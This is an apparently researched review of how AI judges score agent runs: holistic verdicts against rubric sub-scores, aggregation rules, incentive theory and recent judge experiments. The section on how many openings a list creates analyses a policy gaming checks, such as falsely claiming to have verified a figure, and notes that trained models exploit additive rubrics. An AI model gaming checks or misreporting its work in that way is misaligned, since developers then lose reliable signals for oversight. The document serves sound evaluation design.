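It would be unfair to compare six sub-scores with one holistic verdict, since six judgements cost more than one. The fair rival is the holistic verdict repeated six times and averaged. The same formula applies to it, with its own error variance h² and its own correlation q between repeats. Decomposition gives the smaller error if

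s²(1 + (k − 1)r) < h²(1 + (k − 1)q)

So splitting a judgement can help in two ways. The separate questions may be easier than the overall one, which makes s² smaller than h², or errors on different questions may have less in common than errors in repeated answers to the same question, which makes r smaller than q. The second seems likely for AI judges, because a model that overlooks a truncated file listing once will probably overlook it again.

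Suppose, for illustration, that s² and h² are both 1 and that repeated verdicts correlate at 0.8. The average of six repeated verdicts then has an error variance of 0.83, while the average of six sub-scores correlated at 0.6 has an error variance of 0.67. Splitting the judgement therefore accounts only for the drop from 0.83 to 0.67, because averaging repeated verdicts already reduces the variance from 1 to 0.83. If the judge gives all six sub-scores in a single answer and they correlate at 0.9, the variance of their average is 0.92, and the developer would do better to repeat the holistic verdict.

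### When splitting a judgement reduces error

The formula says nothing about whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Decision analysts have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with people estimating quantities or probabilities. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, treated each judgement as a true value plus random error and worked out how much error reaches the final estimate. They considered people who estimate the probability of an event by way of some background event. Applied to an agent run, this gives:

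P(success) = P(success | opened every file) × P(opened every file) + P(success | missed a file) × P(missed a file)

Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not open every file, and that the judge's probability estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the run has a 0.6 chance of success when the agent opened every file and 0.4 when it didn't, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.075, compared with 0.10 for estimating the chance of success directly. If the two chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the combined estimate is slightly worse than the direct one, with a standard error of about 0.108. Success now depends almost entirely on whether the agent opened every file, so most of the error on that question carries through to the result.

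Asking about coverage, the question that exposed the failure in the office example, can still help because the judge can count the files the agent opened instead of guessing. It then only has to estimate the chance of success given that count. Breaking a judgement down around a decisive question helps if the judge can answer that question reliably, but hurts if the judge just replaces one guess with another.

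Experiments with people are consistent with this. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) say that for splitting an estimate to work, the whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not lean strongly in the same direction. They studied estimates made by multiplying parts, where errors in the same direction distort the result most. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

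They then asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or from parts. They measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so 1 is perfect. Estimating from parts reduced error on five of the six very large quantities. For the number of car accidents in the United States in a year, the typical error ratio fell from 93 to 1.9. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement across the six, but that figure comes from subtracting one ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about four times.

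Splitting made estimates of ordinary quantities worse in three cases out of four. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the error ratio rose from 4.9 to 47. The estimators were as unsure of each part as of the total, so splitting only gave them more chances to be wrong. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore advises people to split an estimate only when they can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole. It also recommends making several estimates and combining them.

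A weighted sum of sub-scores is more forgiving than a product and has better evidence behind it. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) derives the conditions under which adding up separate ratings gives more consistent evaluations than rating the whole. In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992), people evaluated the same options twice. The sums contained significantly less random error than the holistic ratings, though rating five attributes instead of three made no significant difference. Splitting up a judgment can also improve accuracy, at least where there is a right answer to check. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students who estimated probabilities by way of a related event gave more reliable and more accurate answers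 to 32 general knowledge questions than students who estimated them directly.

A developer comparing two agents needs to rank them correctly, but more consistent scores do not guarantee a more consistent ranking. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) asked people to rate six imaginary jobs in two sessions two weeks apart. They rated each job as a whole and also on increasingly detailed lists of up to twelve attributes. With more attributes, a job's total changed less between sessions, though each increase in detail helped less than the one before. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores did not improve significantly, possibly because averaging over many attributes also pulls the jobs' totals closer together, so smaller errors can still change their order.

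Cho describes an argument by Armstrong that splitting works best when the parts are about equally important. This is because averaging reduces error less when one score makes up most of the total. If the scores have independent errors, each with variance s², their weighted average has an error variance of s² times the sum of the squared weights. That is 0.17s² for six equal weights, but 0.58s² if one criterion has a weight of 0.75 and the other five have 0.05 each.

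All of this concerns random error in the scores. Cho also cites Mosleh and Bier's 1991 distinction between errors in judging the parts and errors in the model that combines them, such as leaving out an important part or choosing the wrong formula. A rubric that omits coverage has the second kind of error, which averaging scores does not remove.

### From sub-scores to a verdict

Agent runs often need a yes-or-no verdict, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, one of which is vital, such as not deleting the user's files. Suppose also that the judge wrongly fails each satisfied criterion 3% of the time, independently of the others.

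If a run must meet all ten criteria to pass, and the judge has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing each criterion the run meets, a good run passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The judge therefore rejects 26% of good runs. With twenty criteria it would reject 46%. To reject only 5% with ten criteria, its error rate per criterion would have to be about 0.5%.

When every part must pass, good runs are less likely to fail if the judge's errors are correlated than if they are independent. If the mistakes always fell on the same runs, only 3% of good runs would fail. Correlated errors do, however, make an average less reliable.

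An equal-weight sum is much more tolerant of judge errors. With a pass mark of 0.8, a good run fails only if the judge wrongly fails three or more criteria, which happens 0.3% of the time. However, a run can also delete the user's files, satisfy the other nine criteria, score 0.9 and pass. Cho calls sums compensatory because a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when someone is choosing between jobs and will accept a longer commute for better pay, but it is not reasonable here, because good formatting doesn't make up for deleted files.

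A developer can also treat the vital criterion as a gate, so that a run passes only if it meets that criterion and its total reaches 0.8. The deal-breaker exception in the Mediating Assessments Protocol works much the same way. The table assumes that the judge misses 20% of violations of the vital criterion.

| Aggregation rule | Good runs rejected | Runs accepted although they break only the vital rule |
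|---|---|---|
| Sum, pass mark 0.8 | 0.3% | 98% |
| All ten must hold | 26% | 15% |
| Vital rule must hold, and sum of at least 0.8 | 3% | 20% |

Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs are good and the other 600 fail only the vital criterion. Only 40% of the runs that the plain sum accepts are good. The share is 76% under both the gate and the all-must-hold rule, but the gate accepts 387 of the good runs and the all-must-hold rule accepts 295. The gate looks best here because only one criterion is vital and it is known in advance. If several criteria are vital, they all have to become gates, and the rule turns back into all-must-hold.

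A sum also depends on how the criteria are divided. If the office manager's rubric has one criterion for coverage and one for format, they count equally. Splitting format into column names, date style, file name and greeting makes it count four times as much as coverage, although nobody decided that it should. People make a similar mistake when they choose the weights themselves. Cho describes experiments by Weber and colleagues in which people gave an attribute more total weight after it was split into detailed parts.

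Decision analysts have often found that imprecise weights do little harm, and Cho cites Dawes and Corrigan, who argued that departures from the best weights make little practical difference in many settings. This may not carry over to training. Good qualities usually occur together in work that nobody has tailored to the score, so most sensible weightings rank the candidates similarly, but a policy in training can raise the heavily weighted qualities and neglect the rest.

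The remaining option is for a judge to read the sub-scores and then give an overall verdict. The accuracy of this method is harder to predict from statistics, because the judge's weights are unknown and may change from run to run. The judge can notice that one missed file made the whole spreadsheet useless, which a fixed sum would not reflect. But the judge's inconsistency adds to the error, which is presumably part of why formulas did better than experts in hiring.

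### Rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure

In economics, the principal is the person who hires someone to do a job, and the agent is the person hired. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when the job consists of several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder at teaching, or they may drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to drill whatever is on the test.

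In the model, the agent divides effort between tasks at a private cost, C, that depends on how much effort goes to each. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. On a measured task, the agent adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals the bonus. On an unmeasured task, the agent may still put in some effort, because many people like their work up to a limit, but stops when more work would be unpleasant.

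Here is a small example with invented numbers. A teacher spends t₁ units of effort on basic skills, which the school can test, and t₂ on thinking skills, which it can't. The cost of this effort is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The middle term means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. The last term is the teacher's enjoyment of the work. On a fixed wage, the teacher chooses 2 units of each. With a bonus of 1.5 per unit of basic skills, the teacher chooses 4 units of basic skills and 1 of thinking skills. The teacher works harder in total, and test results improve. But if thinking skills are worth three times as much per unit as basic skills, the value of the teaching falls from 8 to 7.

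The result reverses if the tasks support each other. If the middle term is −½t₁t₂ and the enjoyment is 1 per unit instead of 3, the teacher again starts with 2 units of each. The same bonus now leads to 4 units of basic skills and 3 of thinking skills. So measuring only part of a job may or may not distort it, depending on whether the tasks compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this case. If the school can measure basic skills without error, it is

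bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on basic and thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much harder a unit of effort on one task makes a further unit on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder a unit of effort on thinking skills makes the next one. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. In the example with competing tasks, the bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the school would do better to reduce pay slightly as test scores rise. When the tasks support each other, the bonus is 2.5. Noise in the tests lowers a positive bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk.

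Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder who can spend attention on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and good advice, which the homeowner can't. They assume the job is worthless without some care and the builder finds an hour on either task equally burdensome. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus. Any bonus for punctuality moves all the builder's attention to punctuality, whereas a builder on a fixed wage will do a moderate amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

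Evidence from firms fits the theory but isn't a very direct test of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employ their own salespeople while others use independent agents, who typically earn commission. The best predictor of a company employing its own salespeople was how hard it found it to measure each person's sales.

The theory applies to an AI policy only by analogy, because a policy has no wage and doesn't get tired. Criteria compete when steps are limited and an agent uses them on formatting instead of opening the remaining contracts. They support each other when one habit helps with both, as careful reading helps an agent fill in rows accurately and spot an odd renewal clause. The teacher's unpaid effort roughly corresponds to habits the model learned earlier, such as checking that a file listing is complete. If no criterion covers such a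 habit and it uses up steps, training may gradually remove it.

This suggests that a rubric is riskiest when its criteria are precise for minor matters and vague or missing for important ones. Making the minor criteria even more precise could make the agent worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that restricting what the agent can do is another way to direct its effort. In the office example, the developer could remove the agent's ability to send email instead of scoring whether it sent any.

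Misplaced effort is also different from cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. Their main model contains only honest effort and noisy measurement, but they note that an agent who can manipulate the measure creates a similar problem for the principal, because a larger bonus encourages both real work and manipulation.

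### Optimising an incomplete list

The teacher's bonus caused a limited loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss has no limit. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them. The attributes draw on a common resource, so once it is fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

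The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the recommendation system maximises only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the robot shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The robot's objective, which counts only revenue and engagement, is then 10 and can still rise, so the robot continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is now 14.1, less than at the start. Anyone who checked the site halfway would have concluded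 that the objective was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

How harmful that is depends on how bad the minimum is. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The objective must be fixed, continuous and always increasing in the attributes it mentions, and the robot must maximize it. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Pushing the world too far in any direction must also make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for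 every level of value u. One sufficient set of conditions mainly requires diminishing returns, meaning that a further unit of resource adds less value the more of an attribute there already is, and that this added value falls towards zero.

Under these conditions, the theorem holds whichever attributes the list includes, as long as it leaves out at least one. It also applies to a holistic verdict unless the judge considers everything the user cares about.

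Several things weaken the result for rubrics:

- Many criteria are yes-or-no. Once the agent satisfies such a criterion, doing more of the same earns nothing, so the objective isn't always increasing and the theorem doesn't apply directly. An agent that meets every criterion has no further reason to run down what the list omits, though it has no reason to protect it either.
- Some omissions can do only limited harm. The worst possible file name is still just a bad file name.
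- Training usually stops long before the score reaches its maximum. In the website example, stopping halfway would have been ideal, but the designers could not have known this from the robot's score.
- If the robot has to leave every missing attribute as it found it, any gain on its objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes.

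People can also change the list as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does good if its objective always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment and people revise it before conditions change much. The robot must move slowly and not waste resources, since a wasteful one could do great harm for a tiny gain before the next revision. People must also notice what is getting worse, and a developer who scores each step separately may never notice a harm that is visible only across steps.

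### How many openings a list creates

The analysis so far assumes that the judge scores every listed criterion honestly, though with some noise. But a policy may also find ways to fool a check, for example by claiming to have verified a figure when it hasn't. Suppose a rubric has 20 checks, each with an independent 5% chance of being exploitable. The chance that at least one is exploitable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a single holistic verdict also has a 5% chance of being exploitable, the rubric looks far more vulnerable to gaming.

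But fooling one check in an equal-weight sum of twenty gains only a twentieth of the score. On average, a policy could gain 5% of the total score by exploiting either the sum or a holistic verdict. The sum contains at least one exploitable check about two times in three, while the holistic verdict is rarely exploitable but yields the full score when it is. Small gains still matter in training, where an update reinforces whichever attempts scored higher, even by a twentieth, and trained models do exploit sums in this way.

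The 5% for the holistic verdict is also an assumption. A confident final report may fool a judge who is forming an overall view more easily than it fools a check that counts opened files. A developer would have to measure how easy each is to fool.

An all-must-hold rule removes most of the small opportunities to cheat, because it rewards cheating only if every criterion the policy failed to meet honestly is exploitable. The chance of that is 5% with one unmet criterion, 0.25% with two, and about 0.01% with three. However, when exactly one criterion is unmet, fooling that check earns the entire reward instead of a twentieth of it. The incentive to cheat is then strongest on whichever criterion is hardest to meet honestly, which may well be the one that matters most.

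Requiring every criterion to pass also slows honest learning. If a policy meets each of the 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in only 12% of attempts. If the judge also wrongly fails satisfied criteria 3% of the time, about 7% of attempts get a reward. An attempt that meets 19 criteria gets the same reward as one that meets none, so partial progress isn't rewarded. Adding up the criterion scores rewards partial progress, but it also rewards small exploits, because each criterion counts separately.

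All these figures assume that the weaknesses are independent, which is doubtful when one model runs every check. If that model tends to pass confidently worded claims, a single trick may fool many checks. In the extreme case where the 20 checks are either all exploitable or all sound, the chance that at least one is exploitable falls from 64% to 5%, but the chance that a policy can get past the checks on all three unmet criteria rises from about 0.01% to 5%. Requiring every check to pass therefore protects best when the checks fail for different reasons, for instance when one counts opened files, another recalculates the costs and a third compares the final report with the record.

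## Experiments on AI judges scoring single answers

Whether splitting a judgement helps depends on how hard the separate questions are and how correlated their errors are. Researchers have tested both factors in AI judges, mostly on short items such as essays, summaries and chatbot replies. People can label thousands of these, and every judging procedure can use exactly the same text.

### Three ways to ask for scores

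An AI judge can give one overall score or score each criterion. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it batched evaluation when the judge scores all the criteria in one response, and independent evaluation when it scores each criterion in a separate call.

A developer has to decide whether to split the judgement at all, and then whether to score the parts in separate calls. These decisions need different experiments, because comparing batched scoring (all parts in one call) with independent scoring (one call per part) can't show whether either beats a single overall score.

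The format of a judge's verdict also affects its repeatability and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had two small models judge answers to medical and scientific questions, and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but less accurate in all four settings that used the stronger of the two judges. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then stick to it. If so, making a judge write its reasons first can cause it to form an impression early, when the aim was to delay one.

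### The whole rubric or one criterion at a time

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared batched and independent scoring on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts came from nine panels of human-scored material, including chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, dialogues and essays. Three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged every pair twice, once in its own call and once with the text's whole rubric included. Accuracy was the share of verdicts that exactly matched the human label.

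Testing three judges on nine panels gives 27 comparisons between scoring the whole rubric in one call and scoring it in separate calls. The two modes were equally accurate to within five percentage points in 16 comparisons. Seven were inconclusive, two favoured the whole rubric, and two favoured separate calls.

| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric in view (points) | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
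|---|---|---|---|
| All nine panels | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Essays by learners of English | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| The other eight panels | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

The whole rubric did better in two cases, both on the learners' essays. Separate calls did better by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on replies from AI assistants. In the main test, only the two essay gains remained significant after correcting for 27 comparisons.

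Even those gains may not mean that the judges assessed the essays better. All three judges scored far more harshly than the human raters, and scoring less harshly is enough to produce more exact matches. On a five-level scale, Luna's scores were too low by an average of 1.28 levels with separate calls and 1.05 with the whole rubric. The effect also varied with the quality being scored. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

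Switching between whole-rubric requests and separate calls changed Luna's verdict on 24.3% of pairs, compared with 13.8% when the same whole-rubric request was repeated on a sample of texts. But the changes for better and for worse nearly cancelled out. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, mainly because most of the cost came from the text the judge writes for every criterion in either mode.

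### Halo and collapsing criteria

Much of the case for separate calls rests on the halo effect, which is well documented in human raters. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found what looked like an extreme form of it in AI judges. In a single response, each judge compared two answers to a difficult user request on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, as if the judges barely distinguished between them. An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), found that style scores tracked the overall score perfectly, while conciseness was only weakly related to it.

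Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the overall verdict followed from the five scores. They fitted the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + ... + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each β is a weight and ε is whatever the scores fail to explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The share of variance left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off.

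Some of the unexplained variance may be legitimate. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand, and a fixed set of weights can't capture that. But when 90% of the variance is unexplained, a developer can't treat the sub-scores as the reasons for the verdict.

The high correlations are weaker evidence, because a good answer tends to be both correct and complete. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same. All four of their judges are also old now.

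In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried harder to separate halo from real quality. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, then had twelve models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. A statistical model estimated how good each essay was, how harsh each judge was and how hard it was to score well on each quality. Sunkavalli then measured halo by how strongly the differences between actual and expected scores correlated across qualities, as they do when a judge scores an essay higher than expected on one quality and also on the others.

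Halo averaged 0.26 for the AI judges on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. But the human figure came from English essays scored with a different rubric. When the AI judges scored those English essays on the same qualities, they showed less halo than the human raters. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, and the two human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters' figures were 0.53 and 0.59.

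Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The matched check came after the first result was known, and the measure is unstable. The same human raters scored 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed on their own and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the AI judges.

In an exploratory follow-up test on six cheaper judges, scoring each quality in its own call lowered median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch found no general gain in accuracy from separate calls, but they measured accuracy one criterion at a time. Both results can be true, because less halo can make the average of the sub-scores more accurate even if no single sub-score improves.

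In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with one call per criterion. They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they found a different set of 42 to 87 features that responded differently to summaries that experts had rated well and those they had rated badly. The sets overlapped considerably, with only 140 different features among the 282 entries in Gemma's four lists. Still, neither model was simply applying one notion of quality four times. Experts had also distinguished between the four criteria, while crowd workers had rated them almost interchangeably.

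Scoring the criteria separately did not make every score accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for three criteria, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. A simple predictor trained on expert ratings and the models' internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60 on fluency, so those features contained useful information that the models' scores didn't reflect. The wording of the fluency criterion may partly explain the poor agreement. It required summaries to have no formatting problems, and all of them were in lower case, so the judges may have applied the criterion as written while the experts ignored a flaw that every summary shared.

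Weaker judges can also ignore part of a rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 26 AI judges on Thai bar exam essays, where the rubric covers both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One small model gave high marks whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another marked essays down for missing a decisive citation, whether or not the answer was correct. More capable judges each settled on one of two defensible readings of the rubric.

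### Severity

The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was severity, not halo. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge scored the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human reference on average, and the most lenient scored them 30 points above it. All twelve judges correlated with the human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not see this difference in severity. On the English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

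A harsh judge can still rank agents correctly if it is equally harsh on all of them, but its harshness changes the verdicts when there is a pass mark. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed under one harsh judge but would have passed on the human score. Adjusting for the judge's average harshness, using 100 human-scored essays, cut that to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed.

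Scoring each essay several times doesn't fix this. Nine of the twelve judges were already consistent enough with a single score per essay, so averaging more scores mostly makes the result more precise but leaves it wrong. A calibration also doesn't last. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so a team that upgraded its judge halfway through a project would have seen its essays appear to get much worse.

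The wording of the prompt has similar effects. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Design choices rarely changed the judges' overall accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Anyone who adds a long rubric to a judge's prompt may therefore see fewer false positives and more false negatives, and mistake that for better judging.

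### Why more judges help so little

If judges made independent mistakes, a panel of them would correct many individual errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that they don't. Along with the three language models, they tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On all seven panels with graded scales, these judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the assistant replies, for example, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. (This is a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.)

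The researchers then took the 84 wrong answers that Jev had given most confidently on those panels. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. That baseline allows for shared harshness, because it uses how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. A second decision model, from another company, showed a weaker version of the pattern, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

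A jury that took the median verdict of the three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge. It tied on one panel and was worse on the other eight, by 12.8 points on the learners' essays. On 82 of Jev's 84 confident errors, the jury gave the same wrong answer. But a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge is best, so a jury could still protect against picking the worst one.

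Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes. Where several people had rated the text, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that human raters followed conventions missing from the criterion texts, though they call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the second decision model. If they are right, rewriting the criterion would help more than adding a fourth judge that reads the same incomplete text.

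Judges built on models from different companies are somewhat more independent of each other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, but mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result. Across the benchmarks the paper measured, the smallest difference distinguishable from noise ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, while the median improvement that researchers had reported was 0.28 points.

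*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that neither multi-agent judging nor the most advanced models consistently beat simpler judges on software engineering tasks.

### Separate scores against one overall score

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on three large collections of essays. The best weighted kappa with human scores was 0.60 on a collection with one overall score per essay, 0.41 on one with scores for three separate qualities and 0.32 on one with scores for six. These figures can't show whether overall or separate scoring works better for a given set of essays, because each collection used only one format and the essays, writers, scales and human raters also differed.

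The effect of the instructions is more informative because Kucia and colleagues varied them within each collection. Giving the judge the full rubric text instead of just a label improved overall scoring for all five models but usually made separate scoring worse. The best model's kappa for separate scores fell from 0.32 to 0.24 with six qualities and from 0.41 to 0.39 with three. These models are no longer current, and six paragraph-length definitions in one prompt may have been more than they could apply at once.

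Agreement between judges supports splitting only under some conditions. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 AI judges compared answers both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When the analysis kept only stable judgements, every pair of judges agreed more on the attributes than on the overall preference. With a single reading of each item, agreement was nearly the same, at 76.5% on the attributes and 76.7% on the overall preference. Agreement on a core set of 20 attributes was higher, at 81.0%, so the choice of attributes probably matters more than how many there are.

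*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built its own language model, reports the experiment closest to the Mediating Assessments Protocol. DeepSeek-V3 chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers compared its choices with those of experts. For content-writing requests, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.49 when the judge only chose the better answer, and 0.79 when it first marked both answers as pass or fail on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict in the same response.

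That gain is large, but it comes from one judge model and one company's requests. On summaries, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the judge saw the criteria as guidance but still gave only an overall verdict. So part of the benefit may come from telling the judge what to look for, as some researchers have argued about structured interviews.

Checklists replace broad qualities with small, specific requirements. CheckEval, a 2025 method, asks the judge a series of yes-or-no questions. Rao and Callison-Burch credit it with raising agreement. If they mean agreement among judges, that is weak evidence of accuracy, because judges can make the same errors.

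*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares its method, DeCE, with expert judgement. DeCE derives criteria for each question from the requirements of a reference answer, then scores precision (whether what the answer says is correct and relevant) separately from recall (whether it covers what it should). On legal questions, its scores correlated with experts' judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for an AI judge giving a single score. Experts needed to revise only 11.95% of the generated criteria. Some of the improvement may come from the information in the reference answer rather than from splitting the score.

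In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) controlled for that by giving every method the same question, answer and reference answer. The judge decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. One method checked each claim in the answer. Another checked whether the answer covered each point in the reference. A third did both, and a fourth gave an overall verdict guided by a short rubric. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of questions whose answers have several parts.

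| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Overall verdict with a rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Check each point in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Check both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Checking the answer's claims was the worst method, because a judge can confirm every claim in an incomplete answer without detecting what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it checked the reference. Checking in both directions used the most text but was less accurate than checking the reference alone. On questions built around common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the overall verdict for every judge.

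These figures depend on how Zhang built the test. The incomplete answers contained half of the reference's points, and the reference check looks for that kind of omission. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, claim checking did slightly better than the overall verdict. The rubric for the overall verdict also mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for claim checking did not. But the overall verdict still did better on ASQA when Zhang tried other wordings, including one that asked the claim checker about completeness. A developer should therefore decide which kinds of failure matter before choosing what to score separately.

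### From short answers to long runs

The texts in these experiments are much shorter than an agent's trajectory. The longest text on Rao and Callison-Burch's graded panels had 1,114 words, and the essays in Kucia and colleagues' collections averaged 330 to 430. Evidence is easy to find in texts this short, so the experiments mostly measure how a judge applies a criterion to it. In a 150-step run, the judge has to find the evidence first. Separate calls might help more there, because each call can search for one thing, but experiments on short texts can't test that.

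For short texts, most of the cost came from the judge's output. With a long trajectory, reading the input could cost far more than writing the verdict, so five separate calls might cost nearly five times as much as one unless the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

Zhang's most accurate method also relies on a reference that lists everything a complete answer should contain, but agent tasks often have no such reference. In the office example, a judge would have to work out from the run itself how many contracts the folder held.

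Students wrote the essays for human graders rather than for these AI judges, so the error rates are weak evidence of how accurate the judges would be during training, when a policy could learn to exploit a mistake that several judges share.

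## Scoring whole agent runs criterion by criterion

Recent benchmarks measure how well AI judges evaluate a whole agent run with a single verdict, and a few compare this with scoring each criterion separately.

### How well holistic judges do

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, in which 27 models judged 1,019 runs by agents working on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 89.7% of runs, and the weakest model did so on 69.4%.

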